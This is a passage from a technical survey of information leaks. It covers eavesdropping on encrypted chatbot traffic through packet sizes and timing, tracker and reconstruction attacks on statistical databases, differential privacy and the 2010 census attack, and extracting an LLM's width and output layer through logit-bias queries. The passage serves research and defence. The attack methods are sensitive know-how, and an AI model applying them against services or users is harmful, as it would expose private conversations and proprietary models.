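Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. If every token travels in its own packet, an eavesdropper can subtract the fixed overhead from the packet's length to find how many characters the token has. Cloudflare, which runs language models for other companies, gave an example from its own service in which the first two packets of an answer about Portugal were 95 and 93 bytes long. The overhead was 91 bytes, which left four characters for the first token, "Port", and two for the second, "ug".

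*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn et al., 2024) used these lengths to reconstruct the text. Many sentences fit the same lengths. A sentence missing a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun can be completed in about 800,000 ways. The researchers trained two language models to translate lengths into English, much as the later detokenization attack did with cache measurements. One model reconstructed the opening of an answer, and the other reconstructed each later passage using the previous one as context. The attack divided an answer into passages by looking for one-character tokens, which are almost always punctuation because a word's token usually includes the space before it.

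The researchers trained the models on about 550,000 chatbot answers and tested them on 10,000 others. They used a program to score how similar each reconstruction was in meaning to the original, with 1 being a perfect match. They counted a score above 0.5 as finding the topic and a score above 0.9 as an accurate reconstruction.

| Result | First passage (%) | Whole answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic found | 54.5 | 38.0 |
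| Accurate reconstruction | 28.9 | 5.5 |
| Every character correct | 13.8 | 0.3 |

The headline figures of 29 and 55 per cent thus describe only the first passage, roughly a sentence. (*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites slightly lower figures for the same attack, 27 and 53 per cent.) The test for finding the topic was also lenient. In one case, the original said alcohol could harm liver function, and the reconstruction said it could harm sleep patterns. This counted as a success, with a score of 0.66, although it would mislead anyone trying to find out about the user's health.

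Cloudflare pointed out that the eavesdropper also has no way to check his result. A password attacker can confirm a guess by logging in, but a reconstructed conversation may be fluent and still completely wrong. Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples and found that accuracy varied widely with other prompts and models.

On live traffic from OpenAI and Microsoft, the attack identified the topic of 18 to 53 per cent of first passages. It did worst on OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. The attack relied heavily on chatbots' stock phrases, especially at the start of an answer. When Weiss and colleagues trained their model on ordinary web text instead, the attack's success rate fell to about 5 per cent.

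### Whisper Leak

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper who can't read the words of encrypted conversations could still pick out those on one chosen subject from the sizes of the packets and the time between them. The method can work even when a service sends several tokens together, which hides their individual lengths.

The subject was whether money laundering is legal. The Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and sent each version 100 times to most of the 28 models they tested. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added random extra spaces so that prompt caches would not affect the timing. They trained three types of classifier on the recorded traffic, keeping back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

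A classifier's recall is the share of target conversations it catches, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Making the classifier stricter usually raises precision and lowers recall. McDonald and Bar Or combined the two into a score that averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent, and random guessing scores about 50 per cent on their data. For 17 of the 28 language models, the best classifier scored above 97 per cent. They write that 17 passed 98 per cent, but their table shows only 13 at that level. The best classifiers scored between 82 and 84 per cent on Google's Gemini models, and the lowest score was 71 per cent, on a model from Amazon.

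Few real users ask about money laundering, so the researchers also estimated precision with one target conversation for every 10,000 others. For 17 models, they reported 100 per cent precision at 20 per cent recall, meaning the eavesdropper would catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a classifier has recall R and wrongly flags a fraction F of irrelevant conversations, and that there are r irrelevant conversations for every target. For each target conversation, it produces R correct alarms and r × F false ones on average. Its precision is therefore

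R / (R + rF)

For OpenAI's o1-mini, McDonald and Bar Or report 100 per cent precision at 20 per cent recall but only 10.5 per cent at 50 per cent recall. They don't state how many irrelevant questions they used to test the classifier, but their figures fit about 2,343, a fifth of the total. If the classifier wrongly flagged one of these, F is 1/2,343. With 10,000 irrelevant conversations per target, that makes about 4.27 false alarms for every 0.5 correct ones:

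0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) ≈ 10.5 per cent

A single false alarm in the test thus seems to account for the whole drop.

A precision of 100 per cent means only that there were no false alarms among roughly 2,343 questions. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1 in 780, the usual 95 per cent upper limit when a test of that size finds none. At that rate, precision at 20 per cent recall would be about 1.5 per cent. Showing that precision was even 50 per cent would have required about 150,000 irrelevant conversations with no false alarms.

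McDonald and Bar Or warn that their figures are projections from a small test. Microsoft's announcement of the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), repeats the warning but also says that nearly every flagged conversation would be about the sensitive subject. The data neither support nor disprove that claim.

A classifier can be dangerous even when most of its alarms are false. At 10.5 per cent precision, an investigator would find one target conversation in every nine or ten alarms, compared with one in every 10,000 conversations without the classifier. The investigator could also wait until the same person had triggered several alarms. However, the irrelevant questions were on unrelated subjects, so the test doesn't show whether a classifier could distinguish money laundering from a closer subject such as tax evasion.

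McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or did not reply. All the attack results above come from traffic recorded before these fixes.

### Leaks from speculative decoding

Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, a technique inspired by the processor feature that Spectre exploits. A small model or another quick method guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. Several tokens come out together if the guesses are right, but only one does if the first guess is wrong. Predictable passages therefore arrive in larger groups, so the pattern of group sizes depends on the answer.

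Carlini and Nasr (2024) report in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that an eavesdropper can use the time gaps between packets to predict the topic of a conversation and, in more restricted settings, the exact message.

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used packet sizes rather than packet timing, because network delays don't change sizes. They ran a model on a server more than 1,500 miles away and sent it 50 medical questions. After training on 30 traffic recordings for each question, their classifier identified which question a new recording came from 77.6 per cent of the time. A classifier that used only the gaps between packets was right 14.4 per cent of the time, and guessing would be right 2 per cent of the time.

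The success rate depended on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At 0.3, the model gave similar answers each time, but at 1.0 its answers varied more and the packet-size attack was right only 24 per cent of the time. The attacker also knew all 50 questions beforehand. In tests of three other speculative methods, the researchers reworded the questions after training the classifier, and its accuracy fell to between 19 and 40 per cent.

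Making every token look the same length doesn't close this channel, since a packet with three tokens is still longer than a packet with one. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) reported that speculative decoding and similar techniques leak information through packet size and timing in public services too.

Customers can use the same pattern to extract text that a service has stored. REST, one of the methods that Wei and colleagues tested, takes its guesses from a collection of text. When several tokens arrive together, the customer knows that the collection contains that sequence. The researchers extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours from a collection of 120,000 conversations.

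### Recovering conversations and identifying tasks

Researchers disagree about how well providers' defences work. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) argues that the padding and batching used by major providers largely defeat attempts to reconstruct conversations. Zhang, Wu and colleagues dispute this in *NetEcho* (2025). They examined seven common ways of building a chatbot application and found full defences in only one.

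Their attacker uses the same application as the victim and records many conversations and their traffic. He finds the recordings that most resemble the victim's traffic and has a language model write an answer that fits both the recordings and the traffic. Another model then guesses the question, and the process repeats to improve both guesses. Zhang and colleagues report recovering about 70 per cent of the information in each conversation on average. However, they counted a reconstruction as successful if it was at least 50 per cent similar in meaning to the original, a lenient threshold much like the topic test in the 2024 attack. Their main tests also covered specialised medical and legal applications, where an attacker can collect examples close to what the victim is likely to ask.

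Traffic can also reveal which model someone is using and what kind of work it is doing. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models on their own server. A classifier identified the model about 96 per cent of the time in their main test. It could also distinguish two models built on the same base but trained differently afterwards.

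Identifying the type of request was harder. The researchers used six categories, including summaries, computer code and mathematics, and tested the classifier on prompts that it had not seen in training. From the answer's traffic alone, it chose the right category 67.4 per cent of the time, against 16.7 per cent for guessing. (The paper's abstract gives 76.7 per cent, which does not match its tables.) The classifier most often confused code with mathematics, and answers in both categories tend to proceed in steps.

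They also recorded the traffic of groups of agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks. A classifier picked the right type of task out of ten about 85 per cent of the time. With only one agent's traffic, it was right 66.5 or 78 per cent of the time, depending on how the group was organised. When the researchers trained it on one form of organisation and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell to 52 per cent.

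All these tests were closed-world, meaning the attacker already knew the possible models, categories or tasks. They show that the traffic carries information, but they don't measure how many false alarms a classifier would raise on ordinary internet traffic.

### Padding, batching and injected packets

After the 2024 attack, Cloudflare added a field of random length to every packet, and OpenAI and Microsoft later did something similar. Providers can also send several tokens at once or add dummy packets among the real ones.

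The table compares these defences in two tests. The first is McDonald and Bar Or's topic score, which measures how well a classifier detects money-laundering questions to GPT-4o-mini. They chose this model partly because the defences worked less well on it. The second is Wei and colleagues' attack on REST, the most vulnerable speculative method they studied.

| Defence | Topic score (%) | Questions identified with REST (%) | Cost |
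|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5 → 92.9 | 100 → 27 | 5 to 9 times as many bytes of text in the REST study |
| Batching | 98.2 → 94.8 | 100 → 52 | Text appears less smoothly |
| Injected packets | 98.1 → 93.3 | Not tested | 2 to 3 times the traffic |
| Padding to 1,024 bytes | Not tested | 100 → 2 (chance) | 230 times as many bytes of text |

The batches held five tokens in the first test and the output of 20 decoding steps in the second. Batching adds no text, but the user waits longer for each piece. Batching protected most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried it on. However, Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about four tokens at a time, and the researchers still reported 100 per cent precision at 20 per cent recall for attacks on them.

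The topic scores fall by only a few points, but a drop that small may make the attack much less precise. Before Microsoft added padding, its version of GPT-4o-mini scored 93.4 per cent in the main experiment, about the same as it later scored with padding in a separate test. Its estimated precision among 10,000 irrelevant conversations was only 2.3 per cent at 10 per cent recall. OpenAI's version of the model, which scored 98.6 per cent, kept an estimated precision of 100 per cent even at 50 per cent recall. This difference helps explain why Microsoft considers the remaining risk impractical. But the estimates rest on very few false alarms, and McDonald and Bar Or did not publish precision figures for traffic with the defences switched on.

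Random padding is noise, so the averaging rule applies. If a service adds a random 0 to 48 bytes to each packet, the padding has a standard deviation of about 14 bytes. Suppose tokens in answers on one subject are on average one character longer than in other answers. By the averaging rule, an eavesdropper needs about 14², or roughly 200, packets to start detecting the difference. A long answer can contain that many, so the eavesdropper may not need to see the question asked twice. Random padding also leaves the timing of packets unchanged.

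Making every packet the same size removes the differences in length instead of obscuring them. Total traffic would grow by less than the factor of 230 in the table, which counts only the text. With 91 bytes of overhead per packet, as in Cloudflare's example, the whole packet would be about 12 times as large. At 50 packets a second, that is roughly 0.45 megabits per second, far less than a typical video stream. The service would also have to send packets at regular intervals to hide the timing, and keep sending dummy packets after short answers to hide each answer's length.

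## Statistical queries that reveal individual records

A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as how many patients have diabetes, but withholds the individual records. Its answers are calculated from those records, so padding can't protect them the way it can hide the lengths of a chatbot's packets.

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) illustrates the problem with an imaginary university college that has 12 employees. Their salaries total $194,000, or $179,000 when female computer science professors are excluded. Anyone who knows that Dodd is the only female computer science professor can subtract one total from the other and learn that she earns $15,000.

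### Why minimum group sizes fail

As a precaution, the system can refuse any question about fewer than k people. It must also refuse questions about nearly everyone, because the second total above covered 11 of the 12 employees. If k is 2, the system would answer only questions about groups of 2 to 10.

The questioner can still find Dodd's salary. Together, the five women earn $90,000, and the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000. Both questions are allowed, and the difference is again $15,000. Denning and colleagues called the group of four a tracker. They credited this version, which requires a new tracker for each target, to earlier work by Schlörer.

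They then showed that one tracker can serve for the whole database. Any group T will do if it contains at least 2k people and leaves out at least 2k. For a group C that is too small to ask about,

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(everyone)

Together, the two combined groups count everyone once and the members of C a second time, so subtracting the total for everyone from their sum leaves the total for C. The system won't give the total for everyone, but the questioner can get it by adding the totals for T and not-T. In the example, the seven men can serve as T. Dodd and the men earn $119,000, and the women, including Dodd, earn $90,000. Adding these and subtracting the $194,000 that everyone earns leaves Dodd's earnings, $15,000.

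A larger k gives little protection. This method can work until k exceeds a quarter of the database, and a version with two trackers can work up to a third. A system that refused questions about any group smaller than a third of the database would be nearly useless for research. Trackers are also easy to find when the people in a database vary widely. Schlörer found that ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients in one medical database. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't both keep its records completely secret and give exact statistics for any group a questioner chooses.

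Access control doesn't detect statistical queries that together reveal an individual record, because it judges each request separately. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) points out that even mechanisms that track where information came from don't record what the system has already given out. Two users can also pool their answers.

### Noise and repeated questions

The system could add a random number to each answer. If it picks a new number each time, the questioner can repeat the question and average the noise away, as attackers do with response times.

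The system can prevent this by giving the same answer whenever it receives the same question. The questioner may then reword the question, asking first about women and then about employees who are not men. Even if the system recognised every rewording, the questioner could ask many different questions about overlapping groups.

### Reconstructing a whole database

*Revealing information while preserving privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) showed how much an attacker can learn from statistical queries. Suppose a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as 1 for a patient who has a disease and 0 for one who doesn't. The attacker can choose any subset of the people and ask how many have a 1. The system may give any answer within E of the true count.

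The attacker asks about every subset and then searches for a candidate database, a list of n guessed bits that fits every answer to within E. At least one exists, because the true database fits. Any candidate he finds is wrong about at most 4E people, for the following reasons:

1. For any subset, the true count and the candidate's count are both within E of the answer, so they are within 2E of each other.
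2. Consider the people whose true bit is 1 but whose bit in the candidate is 0. Their true count equals the number of people in this subset, and the candidate's count is 0. There can therefore be at most 2E of them.
3. The same argument applies to the people whose true bit is 0 and whose bit in the candidate is 1. There are at most 2E of them too.

If the database covers 10,000 patients and every answer is within 100 of the true value, the attacker correctly recovers at least 96 per cent of the bits. To prevent this, the system would need errors that grow in proportion to the number of patients.

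This attack is impractical because even 100 people form about 10³⁰ subsets. Dinur and Nissim also gave an efficient version, which asks about a moderate number of random subsets. It then assigns each person a value between 0 and 1 using linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many constraints, and rounds each value to 0 or 1. It recovers all but a small fraction of the bits if the errors are small compared with √n.

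The square root arises because a candidate's errors partly cancel. Suppose a candidate is wrong about d people. A random subset includes each of them with probability one half, so the candidate's count for that subset typically differs from the true count by about √d/2 or more. If the candidate is wrong about 1,000 of 10,000 patients, √d/2 is about 16. A few random questions are enough to rule the candidate out if the system's errors are 2 or 3, but errors around 100, which is √10,000, can hide the difference.

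Errors of about √n, where n is the number of people, are acceptable in a large population. They amount to 0.1 per cent of a population of a million, but 10 per cent of a village of 100. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, an article on differentialprivacy.org, quotes the general lesson from a textbook by Dwork and Roth: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy".

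### The attack on Diffix

In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) used linear programming to attack Diffix, a commercial system that let analysts ask unlimited questions. Diffix calculated its noise from the wording of each question and the records the question selected. It also suppressed small counts and restricted how questions could be worded. Its maker, Aircloak, offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks and gave researchers the full data so they could check their results.

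Diffix added more noise for each condition in a question, so Cohen and Nissim couldn't list the members of a random subset. Instead, they wrote short questions that used arithmetic on customer numbers to select an almost random group. A typical question selected customers by multiplying each number by a prime, raising the result to a fractional power and checking whether a particular digit was divisible by 5. They produced 3,500 such questions by varying the arithmetic.

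Cohen and Nissim attacked a table of real loans from a Czech bank to learn which loans had a particular status. They already knew the customer numbers, and the noise in the query answers had a standard deviation of 4. In four ranges of customer numbers, containing between 73 and 142 loans each, they recovered the status of every loan correctly. In simulations with 100 records and the same noise, 1,150 queries gave 95 per cent accuracy and 2,050 gave 99 per cent.

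*When the signal is in the noise* (2018) describes an earlier attack that exploited Diffix's practice of repeating the same noise. Because the noise depended on which records a query selected, an attacker could use it to learn about individuals. Aircloak said it had fixed the flaws behind both attacks. A later version of Diffix no longer lets users choose whose records to count. According to *Diffix Elm* (2022), reconstruction can still work if the table has a column of randomly assigned text, such as an identification code, and the attacker knows every value in it.

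### Differential privacy

Diffix's designers tried to block known attacks. In 2006, Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith instead defined differential privacy, a guarantee that covers every attack on a system's answers. Dwork explains in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that it is meant for a setting where the problems of controlling access, flow and purpose have already been solved.

Let M be a randomised method of answering questions, and let D and D′ be any two databases that differ only because one person's data is in one and missing from the other. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

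Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

The smaller ε is, the less any output can depend on one person. Seeing the output can multiply an attacker's odds that someone's record is in the database by at most e^ε, even if the attacker knows every other record. This also limits how many bits the output can leak.

A count is the simplest case, because adding or removing one person changes it by at most 1. The system adds noise z from the Laplace distribution, whose probability density is

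(ε/2) × e^(−ε|z|)

If the true count is c, the probability density at a published value y is (ε/2) × e^(−ε|y − c|). With one more person, the count is c + 1. The distances from y to c and to c + 1 differ by at most 1, so the densities differ by a factor of at most e^ε at every y, as the definition requires.

| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Standard deviation of the noise | A 50 per cent suspicion can rise to |
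|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 14.1 | 52.5 per cent |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.41 | 73.1 per cent |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.14 | 99.995 per cent |

The noise doesn't depend on the size of the database. An error of 14 hardly matters in a count of 50,000, but it makes a count of 4 meaningless.

Totals need more noise because one person can change a salary total by up to $25,000, if no salary exceeds that amount. At an ε of 1, the noise therefore has a standard deviation of about $35,000. Subtracting one noisy total from another gives Dodd's salary with an error of about $50,000, so the questioner learns almost nothing. The noise also makes the totals for 12 employees nearly useless, but for a college of 12,000 it would be about 0.02 per cent of the total.

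### The privacy budget

Privacy losses add up over several questions. If the system answers one question with ε₁ and another with ε₂, using independent noise, the probability of any pair of answers is the product of the separate probabilities. One person's data can change that product by a factor of at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂, which is e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The operator therefore sets a privacy budget, a limit on the total ε. The system subtracts each question's ε from the budget and stops answering when none is left.

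The privacy budget accounts for past questions, which access control does not. Every question uses part of the budget, whatever its purpose, so the system doesn't need to recognise a tracker or a reworded question. Repeating a question to average out the noise also stops being worthwhile. With a budget of 1, a questioner can ask for a count once and get noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. If he splits the budget over 100 repetitions, the standard deviation for each answer is 141, and averaging the answers only reduces it to 14.

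The disadvantage is that a useful database eventually has to stop answering queries. The operator also has to choose ε, and a system with an ε of 10 meets the definition of differential privacy but guarantees very little privacy.

Differential privacy doesn't protect facts about the whole population. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where the 2020 census recorded 96.7 per cent of residents as White. Anyone can infer that a particular resident is probably White, and the inference would be just as good if she had never filled in the form. The guarantee limits only what her own data adds. It is also weaker for groups whose records reveal the same secret. For a family of five, the factor rises from e^ε to e^(5ε), which is about 148 when ε is 1.

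### The 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after attacking its own earlier tables. It had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. Before publication, the Bureau had swapped some households' records between areas and then relied on combining people into totals to hide individual records.

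One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. One census table shows a single man aged 67 to 69, another shows a single White man of that age, and a third shows that nobody on the block was Hispanic. Anyone who knows the man's address and age can therefore find out the race and ethnicity in his census record. Abowd and colleagues found that only one set of 16 records fits all the tables for the block.

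They did the same for the whole country with 34 sets of tables. For 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records was consistent with the tables when ages above 21 were placed in narrow groups. An attacker can confirm this from the published tables alone. However, he recovers the file after swapping, which differs slightly from people's real answers.

The researchers then matched the reconstructed records to lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, to see whether an attacker could learn each person's race and ethnicity. With commercial lists from around 2010, 68 million of 166 million matches were correct. With perfect lists taken from the census, 208.5 million of 267.8 million matches were correct.

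Critics said these figures meant little without a comparison. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, simulated random guessing and concluded that chance would produce most of the matches. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, guessed that everyone had the most common race and ethnicity on their block. He called this a "non-attack", because census data is supposed to allow such inferences. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) also argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables. This objection was easier to dismiss, because the finding of a single solution for 70 per cent of blocks largely answers it.

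Abowd and colleagues tested similar guesses and confirmed that they did about as well as the reconstruction overall, but replied that the average hides the people at risk. On a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing "White" is right 90 per cent of the time but always wrong about the Asian resident, whom the tables expose. The table gives the percentage of matches with the correct race and ethnicity. The "most exposed" people live on blocks with only one possible reconstruction, are not of the block's most common race and ethnicity, and are the only residents there of their sex and age group.

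| Method | Everyone, commercial lists | Everyone, perfect lists | Most exposed, perfect lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2 | 77.9 | 95.2 |
| Guess the block's most common answer | 45.9 | 76.6 | 2.5 |
| Guess at random in proportion to the block's residents | 39.9 | 66.3 | 20.2 |

This reply shows that the tables leaked individual answers, but gives less evidence of how many people a real attacker could harm. The abstract refers to 3.4 million exposed people, but even with perfect lists the attack matched only 2.4 million of them and got 2.3 million right. With commercial lists, accuracy for exposed people was also about 95 per cent, but that counts only people whom the lists placed on the right block. Only 37 per cent of the commercial records agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age group, and an attacker would not know which ones. Ruggles thinks an attacker would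 give up after finding that most of the data was wrong. However, better lists exist now, and the same method could recover more sensitive details, such as whether a child is adopted.

Abowd and colleagues, many of whom have worked for the Bureau, also tested defences on the 2010 data. With the 2020 method, accuracy for the most exposed group fell to about 22 per cent, close to random guessing. Swapping half of all households left accuracy above 76 per cent.

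The Bureau may no longer be able to use this defence. MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned "noise infusion" in June 2026. The department said that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in its data. The Bureau must now publish less detailed statistics or withhold them. Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, said the planned 2030 data for drawing voting districts would need a complete redesign and would lose much of its detail. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that officials have since conceded that the rule will stop the Bureau from publishing some data.

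A Florida lawsuit also seeks to keep the 2020 methods out of the next census and to have the 2020 figures revised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (2026). A new administration could revoke the ban before 2030. Less detailed tables give an attacker fewer constraints, but they do not guarantee protection in general. The 2010 tables also relied on combining people's data into totals.

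### Leaks from private query systems

Differential privacy covers only the outputs included in the mathematical definition. In *Differential Privacy Under Fire* (2011), Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan examined systems that let analysts run their own programs on the records. The systems added noise to the final answer, but an analyst could also see how long the program took. He could write a program that paused for a long time only if it found a particular patient with a particular disease. The delay would reveal the diagnosis however much noise the answer contained.

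The remaining privacy budget could also reveal whether the patient's record was in the database. A program could ask an extra question only if it found the record, and the analyst could then check how much of the budget was left. These are covert channels, because the analyst's own program sends the signal, as in Lampson's confinement problem.

Haeberlen and colleagues built a system called Fuzz that closes both the timing and budget channels. It gives the program the same fixed time to process each record, waiting if the program finishes early and substituting a default value if it runs over. It also calculates how much of the privacy budget a query will use before the program sees any data. These protections make queries take longer.

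*On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that the noise added to an answer can itself reveal the true answer. The privacy proof for the Laplace mechanism assumes that noise can take any value, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision, and the usual way of generating the noise skips many of the numbers it can store. Suppose a crude generator could produce only 0.3, −0.3, 1.4 and −1.4. A true count of 5 could then give 3.6, 4.7, 5.3 or 6.4, while a count of 6 could give 4.6, 5.7, 6.3 or 7.4. The lists share no number, so any published value reveals the exact count.

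Real generators have far more possible values, but some results can still come from only one of two neighbouring counts. Mironov reported this flaw in all four general-purpose differential privacy systems then publicly available. He proposed limiting the range of the answer and rounding it to a coarser grid after adding the noise, so that neighbouring counts can produce the same published values. Rounding removes the final digits, which analysts didn't need because they were almost entirely noise.

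## Token scores that reveal a layer of a language model

The questioner found Dodd's salary by solving an equation in which her salary was the only unknown. An attacker can copy a program that makes predictions in the same way, even if its parameters are secret. A customer submits the details of a case through an API and gets back a prediction, often with a confidence score, which is the probability the program assigns to it.

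Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked several kinds of program, the simplest of which was logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant to get a total t, and converts t into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Anyone who sees p can calculate t = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each query therefore gives a linear equation in the weights and the constant. A program with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all.

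Suppose a lender's program estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. It uses the applicant's income x and debts y, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and calculates t = ax + by + c. The attacker asks about three invented applicants:

| Income x | Debts y | Probability returned | t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1 | c = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7311 | 1 | a = 2 |
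| 0 | 1 | 0.1824 | −1.5 | b = −0.5 |

He can now work out the program's answer for anyone. An applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 2 gets a t of 4, which gives a probability of 98.2 per cent.

Rounding the scores gives little protection. If the lender's program returned only two decimal places, the attacker would get 1.99, −0.52 and −0.99 instead of 2, −0.5 and −1. In tests on classifiers with several categories, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only the predictions.

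Even a service that returns only "accept" or "refuse" reveals where its decision changes. The attacker can repeatedly halve the range of incomes to find that the lender starts accepting applicants without debts at an income of 0.5, and applicants with debts of 1 at an income of 0.75. Those two points determine the line between acceptance and refusal, so he can copy every decision, though not the probabilities. This takes more queries, an average of about 2,050 for the two-category programs that Tramèr and colleagues tested, compared with 41 when the service returned scores.

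They also tried their attacks on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits on Amazon took 650 queries, 70 seconds and 7 cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. BigML used decision trees, which give no equations to solve, but the confidence score often identified the branch an input had followed. Copying one tree took 1,150 queries.

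Differential privacy, as usually applied to training, protects the people in the training data and not the parameters, so it doesn't prevent this. Tramèr and colleagues gave the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero, which is perfectly private even though anyone can recover the weights.

### The width of a language model

The last step of a language model is also linear. After processing a prompt, the model has a list of d numbers, called h, from which it calculates the logits. The number d is the model's width. The last layer is a table of weights, W, with one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in h by the corresponding number in the token's row and adds up the products. In matrix notation, the list of logits is

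z = Wh

The attacker knows neither W nor h, so he can't solve for the weights as he did with the lender's program. But the vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. Llama 7B, a model whose weights are public, has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Its 32,000 logits depend on only 4,096 numbers, so they can't vary independently. Two groups discovered at about the same time that this reveals the width. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

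The table shows a toy model with four tokens and a width of two. The attacker sees only the logits in the last three columns.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The logits for prompt 3 are twice those for prompt 1 minus those for prompt 2. The logits for any further prompt will also be a combination of the first two columns. The table of logits therefore has rank 2, which equals the width.

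With a real model, the attacker collects slightly more than d lists of logits. Rounding errors keep the extra lists from being exact combinations of the others, so he uses a standard method, singular value decomposition. It splits the table of logits into independent patterns and gives each a singular value, which measures its strength. The patterns from W are strong and those from rounding are very weak, so the singular values drop sharply after the first d.

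Carlini and colleagues tested this attack on six open models and measured the width to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model used only 757 independent dimensions when it ran at normal precision.

The same calculation recovers W, but only multiplied by an unknown matrix. In the toy example, the attacker can use the columns for prompts 1 and 2 as his version of W, with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). If he gives prompt 3 an h of (2, −1), his version produces the correct logits of −1, 3, 2 and −5. The unknown matrix here is 2 × 2, and his h is the real h multiplied by its inverse, so the logits stay the same.

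For a real model, the unknown matrix has d × d entries. Carlini and colleagues proved that no attacker can find W exactly from the logits alone, because a model with a different W and different earlier layers can produce identical outputs. They found a way to roughly halve the number of unknown entries, but it takes too much computation for large models.

### Recovering all the scores from a few

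Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned every logit. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 tokens, for example to stop the model from using a particular word.

These two features were enough to recover the full list. A large bias brings any chosen token into the top five, and the attacker can subtract the bias afterwards. The softmax lowers all the logits in a reply by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. The attacker includes one token in every reply as a reference and learns four other logits per query. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 25,000 queries for each prompt. Finding only the width takes fewer queries, since the attacker needs the logits of just over d tokens.

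With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of the company's models in early 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

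OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The paper's text says the attack on the whole layer also worked on all five models, but a note to its results says the researchers did not run it on the last three, to protect the weights.

The researchers compared their version of W with the real one for ada and babbage, after multiplying it by the d × d matrix that gave the best match. The typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. On open models, a random guess was off by about 0.02 per weight.

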